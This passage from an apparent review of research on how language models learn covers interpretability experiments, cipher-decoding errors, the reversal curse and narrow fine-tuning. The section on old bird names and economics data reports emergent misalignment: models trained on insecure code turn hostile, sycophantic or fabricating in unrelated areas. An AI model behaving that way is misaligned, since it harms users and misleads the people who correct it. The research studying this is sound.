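In another task, the network predicted the next point on a circle, and the hidden number was the radius. The averages formed a smooth curve, and two dimensions explained 94% to 97% of the variation. The researchers trained the network on randomly chosen radii but drew the curve from 24 evenly spaced ones, so the order also held for radii the network had almost certainly not seen. Moving along the curve changed the radius of the predicted points as intended. For rectangles, which have two hidden side lengths, the averages lay on a two-dimensional surface.

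All of these hidden numbers are easy to infer. One example gives k, and one point gives the radius of a circle with a known centre. The results show that transformers can represent a hidden quantity in an orderly way and use it, but the experiments don't test whether a network weighs several possible values by their probabilities, as the posterior predictive formula requires.

### Copying tokens and copying concepts

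The same model can also contain mechanisms like those the next-token account describes. Earlier research identified attention heads called induction heads, which copy text from earlier in the prompt. Suppose a model splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". When "w" appears again, an induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time and raises the probability of "ax". This requires no information about birds and works equally well on nonsense.

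Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a second type of head that copies whole words or names. Their test relied on the fact that copying one token differs from copying a word several tokens long:

1. Give the model a string of random tokens followed by a name such as "waxwing", then repeat the random tokens up to the point where the name should start again.
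2. Save the output of one attention head at that point.
3. Insert it into a run in which the first copy of the string and the name have been replaced by other tokens.
4. Supply "w" and measure whether "ax" has become more probable.

A head that carried only the next token would raise the probability of "w" but not of "ax", so heads that do raise the probability of "ax" may be copying the whole word. To find ordinary token-copying heads, the researchers used random tokens instead of names and measured the effect on the next token.

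The researchers tested four models with about seven or eight billion parameters each: two Llama models, OLMo-2-7b, and Pythia-6.9b. The best token-copying heads and the best concept-copying heads overlapped little. Token-copying heads tended to attend to the token about to come next, and concept-copying heads to the last token of the upcoming word, where other studies had found information about a word's meaning. Some heads attended to both. As a control, the researchers looked for heads that raised the probability of later tokens in a random string. The largest effects were at most a third of those for names, so the concept-copying heads aren't just copying several tokens at a time.

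Feucht and colleagues then disabled each type of head by replacing its outputs with their average over unrelated text. The model had to continue a list that repeated or transformed ten words from an earlier list. This is what happened in Llama-2-7b:

| Task | Without concept-copying heads | Without token-copying heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into English | Accuracy fell | Little change |
| Synonyms and antonyms | Accuracy fell | Little change |
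| Copying nonsense tokens | Little change | The model failed |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

The model can still copy English words after either kind of damage because it can use the other route. OLMo and the other Llama model gave similar results, but disabling token-copying heads had a less clear effect in Pythia. The separation between the routes was also weaker when every word was a single token, possibly because token-copying heads can then help with meaning too.

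With 32 token-copying heads disabled, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy, rearranging the clauses and changing a preposition but keeping most of the meaning. Llama-3-8b replaced a loop in Python code with a shorter expression meant to do the same thing. These are selected examples, and the researchers chose the number of disabled heads because it showed the effect clearly. But if the models could only copy token by token, disabling these heads would be more likely to produce wrong words than different wording with much the same meaning.

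Patching gave more systematic evidence about meaning. The researchers saved the outputs of 80 concept-copying heads while Llama-2-7b was translating a word from Spanish to Italian, then inserted them while it was translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model tended to produce the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. The outputs of another set, called function-vector heads, encode which task the prompt calls for. Patching these changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. Content and task are therefore partly separable, much as country and kind of answer are in Gemma.

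These results suggest that both accounts describe parts of one model, though neither fits exactly. The token-copying heads rely on which token followed which, but in the prompt rather than in statistics learned during training. The concept-copying heads work with something more abstract than tokens, but the word they copy appears in the prompt, so it isn't latent in the way a hidden topic or rule would be. Function-vector heads come closer to inferring a latent concept, because the prompt never states the task.

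In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads, which copy tokens, in 12 models. They found that function-vector heads contribute most of the ability to learn from a few examples, especially in larger models, and that many of them begin training as induction heads. Feucht and colleagues similarly found that some of the best concept-copying heads in OLMo had been good at copying tokens earlier in training, although the pattern was less clear in Pythia. Token copying may therefore be a step towards more abstract processing as well as an alternative to it.

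### Recalling a state and choosing a rhyme

Anthropic's researchers looked for intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. Their main report, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), replaces the parts of the network that process each position separately with a substitute that, like a sparse autoencoder, works with individual features. The researchers label each feature by looking at what activates it, then trace how the features affect one another and the output. This gives a graph of the route from prompt to answer. Because the substitute isn't exact, they check the graph by changing the corresponding features in the original model.

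In one prompt, the researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which combined with features for saying a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones but kept the question the same, Claude answered "Sacramento". Changing the unstated place had also changed the answer in Gemma. The graph also contained a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so both the two-step route and a learned association contributed to the prediction.

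*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes an example in which researchers also changed the operation. The prompt asked for the opposite of "small". When they replaced the values representing "antonym" with those for "synonym", Claude produced "little" instead of "large".

Anthropic's rhyme experiment examined how Claude chooses a rhyme. In one couplet, the first line ends in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Claude had begun the second line. They had expected it to write most of that line before choosing a rhyme. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led sensibly to "green" but no longer rhymed. They also tried randomly chosen words in 25 poems, and Claude ended the line with the inserted word 70% of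 the time.

The first word of the second line is "His", so a feature for "rabbit" does little to predict the next token. We would expect this kind of information under the context-prediction account, and the interventions show that Claude uses it. They don't show which training losses produced it. Ma and Rui's results on rhymes suggest that the finding may not extend to all models.

The researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and most of the published cases come from that quarter. These cases show that Claude can recall an intermediate fact or choose a rhyme in advance, but they don't reliably indicate how often it does so.

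A later Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026), looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers found a direction in the model's activations that, on average over 1,000 prompts, tends to make the model produce that token now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the directions for "halfway" and "done" became active although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. In the last few layers, the active directions switched to those for the predicted next token. When the researchers suppressed these representations, models could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but they struggled with more complex internal reasoning. The method is approximate, gives mostly unreadable results in roughly the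 first third of the model and, in its basic form, covers only concepts that fit in a single token. Still, the results suggest that models rely on the concepts they can report for harder problems but not for much of their fluent prediction.

### Whether researchers find what they look for

One objection to these experiments is that researchers find the concepts they look for. Hong and colleagues chose countries, companies and simple shapes, then searched for parts of the model that responded to them. They acknowledge that all their concepts are easy for people to understand and that their geography prompts were only in English. A model might also use intermediate variables that have no human name, and a search for countries would miss them. The method in the Gurnee study is less restricted because it ranks every token in the vocabulary, but its results are still expressed in words.

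Patching answers part of the objection because it tests predictions that can fail. If the heads in layer 24 had carried only calling codes, inserting their output would not have produced the right capitals. The researchers selected the heads with the largest effects, which tends to exaggerate the figures, but this is less of a problem than it might seem because the same heads worked for several kinds of place and answer, and for companies.

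Showing that a representation concerns only the concept in its label is harder. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) reports that changing one feature often affects many concepts, even in idealised settings, and that this can happen when the features occupy separate spaces. Patching with the difference between Gemma's vectors for Italy and Spain may therefore change more than the country. Hong and colleagues also check the kind of answer, and Feucht and colleagues check the language, but neither group rules out side effects on properties it didn't measure.

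In the best-known Gemma test, the new capital did not become the top prediction in more than half of the cases outside the 40% figure, and in up to 27% it stayed outside the top ten. In these cases, the original country may have remained available through other heads, or the model may have relied partly on a direct association, as Claude did with Dallas and Austin. Researchers could test these explanations by comparing cities that often appear in text alongside their capital with equally familiar cities that rarely do. If the model uses direct associations, patching the country should change its answer less often for the first group.

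## Shift ciphers: accuracy that depends on how probable the answer is

The strongest behavioural evidence for the next-token account comes from tasks in which a simple rule determines the answer. How probable the answer is as English text should not affect accuracy on these tasks, but for language models it often does.

A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. With a shift of 3, "cat" becomes "fdw", and moving each letter back three places recovers the message. Someone who had worked out this rule could decode nonsense as accurately as ordinary English, and would find a shift of 2 no harder than a shift of 3. A system that relied on how often tokens follow one another would do better with ordinary English than with nonsense, and better with the shifts that people use most.

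### Predicting errors from the training task

The training task may help to predict a model's mistakes even if it doesn't reveal how the model works. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses it this way. A model gets more practice at tasks that are common in internet text, so it should do better at them than at rare tasks that are no harder. It has also learned to produce probable text, so it should lean towards probable answers when it is unsure, even when the task has only one right answer.

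They tested 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. For the ciphers, the prompt named the shift and gave one example sentence with its encoded version, and the models had to answer without writing out any steps.

To vary the probability of the answer, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news site. They made a second set by replacing some words with unlikely ones, and a third by shuffling the words of the second, which produced sentences such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" They encoded all three sets with rot-13, a shift of 13. GPT-2 gave the encoded versions similar probabilities, so any difference in accuracy should come from the answers and not the inputs. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the news sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones.

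To vary how common the task was, they encoded the news sentences with each of the 25 possible shifts. The most common shifts in a large sample of web text were 13, which people use in online forums to hide spoilers; 3, which Julius Caesar used; and 1, the simplest example. GPT-4 scored 82% with a shift of 1, 76% with 3 and at least 50% with 13, but less than 3% with any other. GPT-3.5 scored 21% with 13 and zero with the rest. Frequency doesn't explain everything, since 13 was by far the most common shift in the sample but GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3.

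GPT-4 showed similar gaps on other tasks:

| Task | What varied | More probable case | Less probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a reversed sentence back in order | Ordinary or shuffled sentence | 97% | 53% |
| Make an acronym from a list of words | First or second letter of each word | 76% | 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical or reverse order | 80% | 32% |
| Apply a formula to a number | Celsius to Fahrenheit, or a similar formula with no special use | 33% | 0% |

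Some of the rare tasks may be harder. Picking out the second letter of a word probably takes more work than picking out the first. But sorting numbers is a useful control, because web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80% on them. The gap between shifts of 2 and 3 is also hard to explain by difficulty, because a shift of 2 requires less counting, yet GPT-4 scored only 2% on it.

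The wrong answers followed the predicted pattern too. When McCoy and colleagues changed one word of a sentence to a similar but unlikely one, both models produced the likely word more often than the correct one. GPT-4 decoded "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own". With a shift of 10, its answers were often unrelated to the message, and some were famous quotations, including the start of Hamlet's soliloquy.

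A general preference for probable text doesn't explain some other errors. With a shift of 2, GPT-4 turned "decision" into "decryption", a much rarer word, and "political climate" into "programming language". The subject of ciphers in the instructions had apparently influenced the answer. The latent-concept account would explain this as the model inferring the text's topic, although simple associations between "cipher" and "decryption" would have the same effect.

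### Reasoning models

OpenAI trained o1, unlike these models, to write a long chain of thought (a series of intermediate steps) before it answers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the study on o1-preview, the version available in September 2024.

o1's accuracy still depended on how probable the answer was, ranging on shift ciphers from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The task's frequency mattered much less, and on the original tests o1 did about as well on rare tasks as on common ones. A difference reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder. With improbable answers, o1 decoded a shift of 13 more accurately than the much rarer shift of 12.

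The length of o1's hidden chain of thought is another measure of difficulty. OpenAI hides the text but reports the number of tokens. On acronyms, o1 was almost equally accurate with first letters (100%) and second letters (99.9%), but it used far more tokens for the second letters.

Much stronger models have come out since, but no one appears to have published a repeat of this experiment on a leading model from 2025 or 2026, so the current size of the effect is unknown. A repeat would need to withhold tools, because a model that can run code could decode any shift exactly. It would also need to count the tokens the model uses as well as its errors, since the best models may make very few errors.

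A smaller example comes from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), which tested OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. Asked to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3, GPT-4o described the method correctly and answered "ranker zlmqwe". It applied the shift correctly to the second word, which decodes to nonsense, but not to the first, which should be "rakibo". The model seems to have replaced "rakibo" with an English word that shares its first two letters, though one answer can't show how often this happens.

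### A reader who knows the rule but misreads letters

A preference for probable answers doesn't show that a model has failed to infer the rule. Suppose a reader knows rot-13 perfectly but misreads one letter in twenty, and is equally likely to mistake it for any of the other 25 letters. The last word of the message about the bridge appears to be "bjy", which decodes to "owl". The reader also knows that "own" would be "bja". By Bayes' rule,

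p(own | bjy) / p(owl | bjy) = p(own) / p(owl) × p(bjy | own) / p(bjy | owl)

Both words start with the same two letters, so only the last letter matters. The probability of seeing "y" is 0.95 if the word is "owl" and 0.05/25 = 0.002 if it is "own", so "y" is 475 times as likely if the word is "owl". But if "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" in that sentence, the odds are 2.1 to 1 in favour of "own". The reader should therefore answer "own", with 68% confidence, despite knowing the cipher. If the reader misread only one letter in a thousand, the probability of "own" would fall to 4%.

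McCoy and colleagues use the same formula to explain why they expected the effect. A model that has learned the cipher imperfectly will treat several answers as possible, and the prior probability of each answer will then influence the choice. They say that a model could behave this way without computing a prior or a likelihood. They also expect people to make the same mistake with "owl". In an earlier experiment they cite, people often took "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter received the candle.

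So the fall from 51% to 13% is compatible with both accounts. The differences between shifts are harder to explain if the model has inferred the rule. Misreading letters should lower accuracy as much with a shift of 3 as with a shift of 2. Uncertainty about which shift applies can't explain the gap either. Rot-13 is about 60 times as common in web text as a shift of 2, but on the figures above a single letter of the worked example would favour the right shift by 475 to 1, and the example was a whole sentence.

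Alternatively, GPT-4 may have identified the correct shift but been unable to apply it, much as the networks that Mittal and colleagues tested inferred rules but misapplied them to unfamiliar inputs. The latent-concept account would then be right about the inference, but the model could still apply only ciphers it had practised, as the next-token account claims.

The size of the shift can help distinguish a general procedure from a set of memorised ciphers. A model that moves through the alphabet one letter at a time, with some chance of error at each step, should make more mistakes on larger shifts, however common those shifts are. If the model has memorised particular ciphers, its accuracy should depend on how common each one is and not on the size of the shift.

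### Probability, memorisation and noisy steps

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, ran this test on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B. They sorted seven-letter strings into five groups by probability, from common words such as "shrines" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw", and encoded them with every shift from 1 to 25. GPT-4 scored zero with most shifts when it had to answer directly, but its average accuracy rose to 32% when told to decode one letter at a time and write down each result.

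Accuracy fell as the shift increased from 1 to 12, then rose again as the shift approached 25. A general procedure would produce this pattern if it could move in either direction through the alphabet, because moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward one. Decoding a letter with a shift of n would then take min(n, 26 − n) steps. If each step had a 1% chance of going wrong, the model would correctly decode 81% of seven-letter words with a shift of 3, 43% with a shift of 12 and 93% with a shift of 25.

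GPT-4's mistakes on individual letters support this explanation. With shifts of 20 to 23, they clustered at the letter reached by moving the right number of places in the wrong direction. A model that had only memorised letter pairs from common ciphers would have no obvious reason to make them. GPT-4 writes only the encoded letter before producing each decoded one, so most of this counting, or whatever it does instead, must happen inside the forward pass.

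The noisy procedure predicts that accuracy should be lowest at a shift of 13, at 40% in the example above. Accuracy instead rose sharply there, as we would expect if the model had memorised the most common cipher. GPT-4 also did better when the answer was more probable. With a shift of 13, it decoded 70% of the most probable words and 26% of the least probable. In a statistical model of GPT-4's results, the answer's probability, the shift's frequency and the number of steps all had clear effects. However, other common shifts, such as 1 and 3, also need few steps, so the evidence for memorisation depends heavily on the result for 13.

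Prabhakar and colleagues also compared the letters GPT-4 wrote down with its final answer. The model sometimes gave a wrong answer after writing a correct series of letters, and sometimes gave the right answer after an incorrect series. The table is based on 100 words of each kind.

| Words | Shift | Correct letters, wrong answer | Incorrect letters, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable | 4 | 7 of 26 | 34 of 74 |
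| Least probable | 4 | 14 of 21 | 1 of 79 |
| Most probable | 13 | 1 of 16 | 55 of 84 |
| Least probable | 13 | 9 of 16 | 19 of 84 |

With a shift of 4, GPT-4 rejected two-thirds of its own correct decodings when they spelled nonsense. A Bayesian reader would do something similar. GPT-4 wrote all seven letters correctly for only about a quarter of the words, so a mistake is a reasonable explanation when the letters spell an improbable string.

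The model corrected itself more often with a shift of 13, even for nonsense. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that it has two routes to the answer, one through the letters it has written and one directly from the encoded word. Claude similarly had both a two-step route and a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. For the direct route in ciphers, GPT-4 has probably memorised which letters, or short groups of letters, rot-13 exchanges. It is unlikely to have memorised whole encoded words, because hardly anyone will have posted "xcbrouw" in rot-13. Its knowledge of the letter exchanges comes from token statistics, but it generalises to strings the model has never seen.

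The researchers also replaced the letters with numbers, so that the task needed the same arithmetic but no alphabet, and GPT-4 was almost perfect. It could therefore carry out the rule but had difficulty applying it to letters. When they told it to work through the same steps but write an asterisk in place of each letter, accuracy dropped to about the level of direct answers. The model needed the written letters to finish the task, so its success with them is not evidence that a single forward pass can decode the whole word.

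### Measuring the prior

The Bayesian explanation would be more convincing if researchers could measure a model's prior separately and use it to predict the model's errors. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) began to do this in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*. They gave three small models random strings and asked which shift had produced them. Random strings contain no evidence for any shift, so a model with no preference would give all the shifts the same probability.

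All three models clearly preferred some shifts to others. The 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 strongly favoured one small shift, possibly because of Caesar's cipher, while Meta's Llama 3.2 3B spread its probability more widely and gave more of it to large shifts. But because the prompts contained no evidence, the prior that Cheng and colleagues' method recovers is essentially the model's average answer. A model that uses a prior to weigh evidence could produce the same result as one that simply tends to write "3" after the word "cipher". Cheng and colleagues don't claim that the models use Bayesian inference internally. They also didn't measure how well the models decode, so we can't tell whether the models are best at decoding the shifts they prefer.

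*Rashid* (2026), a study of how models learn an unfamiliar language from a prompt, found a similar preference for familiar answers. It replaced each letter with another according to an unknown key and asked a model to identify the language. The model consistently guessed English when the text was in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, though it often recognised Polish. A strong prior for English would explain the wrong guesses, but the model couldn't undo the cipher, so it may have had little usable evidence to outweigh that prior.

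Activation patching would test more directly whether a model has one procedure or several memorised ciphers. Hong and colleagues changed the number a small network added by moving its internal vector along a line. If a language model represents a cipher's shift in the same way, changing the represented shift from 3 to 5 should move every decoded letter two places further back, in nonsense as well as in English. If it stores familiar ciphers separately, researchers might be able to switch it from a shift of 3 to rot-13, but they could not switch it to a shift of 5.

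## What fine-tuning on narrow data teaches a model

The cipher experiments are limited because nobody knows exactly what the models were trained on. Researchers have more control when they fine-tune a model on one narrow subject and then test it on others. If fine-tuning changes a latent concept, the model's answers should also change on subjects absent from the new data, as in the example with two document types.

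### Naming a city from its distances

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between known cities and Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, which were given names such as "City 50337". They used only known cities at least 2,000 km from these five, so that the model couldn't simply pick up the name of a nearby city, and added random errors to the distances so that these wouldn't match figures the model might have memorised.

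If City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney, it lies somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A distance from a second city usually narrows it to two points, and a distance from a third identifies the right one. To name the city, the model must therefore draw a conclusion from facts that are spread across its training data and absent from the prompt. This is called out-of-context reasoning.

After about 5,000 examples per place, the models' distance predictions were wrong by 283 km on average. When the researchers asked what a coded city was, the models named it correctly 56% of the time, without writing out any steps. They also gave an average probability of 57% to the right local food when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. The study included four other tasks:

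| Task | Training examples | Hidden fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Single flips of a named coin | The coin's bias | Low accuracy, but the answers of 22 out of 24 models showed whether the bias was 0.7 or 0.8 |
| Functions | One input and output of a named function | The function's definition | Correct definitions for most simple functions, but difficulty with ones that both multiply and add |
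| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions | Poor, but better than guessing |
| Parity | Whether a sum of several variables is odd or even | Each variable's value, 0 or 1 | Average probability of 80% for the correct value |

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks on which the researchers compared them, which left out the functions task.

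The next-token account can explain some of this. GPT-3.5 could already predict roughly how far Paris is from Sydney, so "Paris" and "City 50337" came to precede similar numbers. Im and colleagues found that networks learn early which tokens are interchangeable in this way. But the model also had to apply its information about Paris to questions about countries and food, none of which appeared in the new data. If the next-token account includes this step, it is close to the claim that the model learned which city the code stands for.

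The model probably inferred this during training. When Treutlein and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning it on them, it did worse on every task and essentially failed on the cities, coins and parity tasks. They conclude that the fine-tuned model probably didn't recall its training examples and infer the answer from them in a single forward pass.

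### Facts learned in one direction

Fine-tuning also fails to teach a model to recall facts in reverse order, which looks much easier. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings, all with the name and description in the same order. The table shows how often the largest version of GPT-3 gave exactly the right answer to new questions.

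| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the training facts put the name before the description, the model gave the correct name no more probability after the description than it gave a random name from the training data. Larger models did no better, and neither did models that saw other facts in both orders. GPT-4 showed a similar gap for real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training data.

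The direction of the gradients explains the failure. Training the network to predict the film's title changes what it retrieves at "Daphne Barrington", much as Katz and colleagues found that training writes "Paris" at the position of "Obama". The sentence doesn't train the network to predict the name from the title, because the name comes first. Berglund and colleagues call the update myopic for this reason. The context-prediction account implies the same asymmetry.

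The latent-concept account has more difficulty here. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common names, and the film's title follows Daphne Barrington's name with probability 0.5 and each of the others with probability 0.00001. Someone who treated these figures as knowledge about who directed the film could use Bayes' rule to name her with 98% confidence. GPT-3 had learned something like these probabilities but couldn't use them in reverse, to get from the title to the name. Its weights evidently stored a link from the name to the description, not a fact it could state in either order.

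Training in both directions helps, as we would expect if the direction of the loss is the cause. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text forwards and backwards, keeping names in their normal order, and the models did far better on reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on reversals for GLM, a model that learns by filling in gaps, and 0% for Llama.

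### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

The models can reverse a fact when they see it in the prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared in-context learning with fine-tuning, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model was almost always right about the reversed facts when the whole set of invented celebrities was in the prompt, but its accuracy was close to zero after fine-tuning on the same set.

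The second figure comes from a test in which the model had to choose from four names, so guessing would give 25%. The fine-tuned model scored below that because it always preferred names it had learned to produce as answers, whatever the description. The figure therefore reflects this preference as well as missing knowledge.

The gap was smaller on other data. In one test, the researchers replaced the words in real facts about 110 categories of animals and objects with nonsense, so that "grud" might mean "dog". Fine-tuned models then got some reversals right, possibly because related facts gave them another way to reach the answer. Putting the facts in the prompt still generally worked better, but it barely helped with categories that had only one fact in the data.

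Lampinen and colleagues also gave a model the data in its prompt and had it write out reversals and other inferences. Adding these to the fine-tuning data raised accuracy on the reversed celebrity facts to about the level reached with the data in the prompt, and above that level on some other tests. So the model could store the reversed facts once the training data contained them.

This seems to contradict Treutlein and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning did better than the prompt. The models and amounts of data differed, but so did the tasks. A model can reverse a fact in the prompt just by finding a sentence and reading it, whereas naming a city from 200 distances requires combining them, which is hard to do in one forward pass. Fine-tuning can spread that work over thousands of updates.

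The two results on fine-tuning are consistent for a similar reason. GPT-3.5 already linked Paris to France and French food before fine-tuning, so connecting the code to Paris was enough to answer many questions, all of which started from the code. Daphne Barrington and her film were both new to the models, so the models had no existing knowledge to connect them to. Functions are a partial exception, because the models could also work out an input from an output after seeing only examples that went from input to output. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models already knew how to invert simple functions.

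### Old bird names

A model can also learn something much broader than its training data seems to contain. Betley and colleagues reported in December 2025 that a model trained on outdated bird names behaves as if it were in the nineteenth century. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of several cases where training data has effects far outside its subject.

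Bayes' rule suggests an explanation. Three kinds of author might have written the new data: an ordinary modern assistant, a nineteenth-century writer, or a modern assistant that follows a narrow rule of using old names only for birds. The original training data contains plenty of nineteenth-century writing but hardly anyone who follows the narrow rule. Suppose the nineteenth-century writer starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the narrow rule with 1 in 10 million. Both would use an old name half the time, and the ordinary assistant 1% of the time. After five old names, the nineteenth-century writer is about 31,000 times as probable as the ordinary assistant, and still 1,000 times as probable as the narrow rule. The narrow rule fits the new data equally well, but the broad concept is more probable because it was more common in the original training data.

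The argument depends on that last condition. If the narrow rule made each example 10% more probable, it would overtake the nineteenth-century writer after 73 examples. Modern phrasing in the training answers could easily provide that much evidence. The explanation therefore works best for datasets that contain little except the names. It also implies that adding a few modern answers on other subjects should greatly limit the persona's spread.

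The amount the weights have to change plays the role of the prior, although gradient descent doesn't literally calculate these odds. A network trained on many nineteenth-century books can already write in their style, so fine-tuning may only need to make that style more likely, whereas it would have to build a rule that applies only to birds.

Emergent misalignment may have the same cause. Betley and colleagues also found that models trained to write insecure code gave harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects, and authors who are malicious in general are probably more common in training data than authors who are malicious only in code. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) summarises later research as showing that the broad change is easier for a model to learn than the narrow one, and that persona features inside models help to cause it.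 *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained to be sycophantic or to make things up in one field did the same in others, while an "evil" character carried over less strongly. But the effect varied in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), which applied the same insecure-code training to copies of a model saved at different points in its original training. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer. If models adopt a concept because it is common in the training data, it is odd that the same fine-tuning changed these copies in opposite directions.

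### Economics lessons and political opinions

Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that looks harmless. They wrote right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to 200 economics questions in dry academic prose, and trained a model on each set. They then asked the models about subjects such as criminal justice, the environment and holidays, and used another model to score how far each answer leaned left or right. The model trained on right-leaning answers moved right on most subjects, and the one trained on left-leaning answers moved left. Answers to questions with no political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. Multiple-choice questions, which didn't need a model to score the answers, showed the same pattern.

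Another dataset contained accurate advice on food safety, rewritten in the voice of a wellness magazine. Training on it made the model more credulous about health, religion and even architecture, while training on the same advice in a scientific tone made it slightly less credulous. The content was the same, so the difference must have come from the style, which is evidence about the kind of person writing. A model trained on a music snob's praise of classical music moved politically right on some subjects but left on the environment, which looks more like the views of a particular character than a position on a political scale.

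Two findings don't fit a coherent political persona. Right-leaning models tended to turn right at a fork and stir clockwise, while left-leaning ones tended to turn left and stir anticlockwise. An association with the word "right" explains this, but a political outlook doesn't. The right-leaning model also became more extreme on prompts designed to elicit hard-left views, where its score rose from 0.11 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. That was slightly more than its rise from 0.09 to 0.28 on hard-right prompts. Unless the judge was counting right-wing remarks in the answers to the hard-left prompts, fine-tuning must also have weakened the effect of the model's training to avoid extreme content in general.

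The researchers also put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt. This produced most of the shift on new economics questions but much less on other subjects. They conclude that prompting shows the direction in which fine-tuning will generalise and that fine-tuning goes further. However, the fine-tuned models had seen up to 200 examples four times each, so the comparison can't separate the effect of how the model learned from the effect of how much data it saw.

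Broad effects also have limits. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, political shifts were weaker on subjects further from the training data. Training on invented documents about factory farming, gig work and excessive medical diagnosis changed the models' attitude to those topics but not their behaviour on practical tasks.

### A constant vector

A simpler explanation of out-of-context reasoning is that fine-tuning adds nearly the same vector to the network's internal state for every input. Researchers call this a steering vector because they can add one by hand to steer a model's output. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for such vectors in Gemma 3 12B after fine-tuning it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

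In one task, the model learned to always choose either the risky option or the safe one in a series of made-up situations. It could then describe itself as risky or cautious, although those labels never appeared in the data. The researchers trained extra weights in a single layer and recorded the vectors these weights added at 40 positions, half of them in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all of the vectors lay along one line. The same was true for tasks with coded cities and functions.

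They then discarded the extra weights and trained one vector directly. This produced out-of-context reasoning at least as well as the extra weights had. They added the vector just before the answer in the risk task, and only at the code name in the city and function tasks. The vector extracted from the cautious model's extra weights matched words for caution and reduction in several languages. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represents the relevant concept, that many later computations use this representation, and that fine-tuning finds a vector that activates it.

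Some of their results complicate this. When the researchers added extra weights to every layer, the model learned almost nothing it could use on the city and function questions, so the simple solution appeared only when they restricted the training. The vector for a coded city also pointed in a very different direction from the difference between the vectors for the city's real name and its code, and repeated training runs gave different vectors. If the model already has a single vector for London, training doesn't reliably find it. Several directions must have much the same effect on later layers.

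Minder, Dumas and colleagues found a similar constant change in 33 fine-tuned models (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025). They ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between the two models' internal vectors at the first few tokens. This average revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it. When they added the average to the internal vectors of a model trained on false facts about baking and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model produced something like a baking manual.

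Six of these models had emergent misalignment, and all six had seven or eight billion parameters. This conflicts with *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which reports consistent emergent misalignment above 200 billion parameters and none below 70 billion. The training data may explain the difference, because Minder and colleagues chose models whose data produced an especially strong effect.

The researchers suspect that the model overfits to a concept that every training example shares. If all the examples are about baking, a constant push towards baking lowers the loss on each of them, and the training data contains no unrelated text on which the push would raise the loss. Removing the push made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data but better on other text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly eliminated the push, though the model sometimes learned the intended material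 less well.

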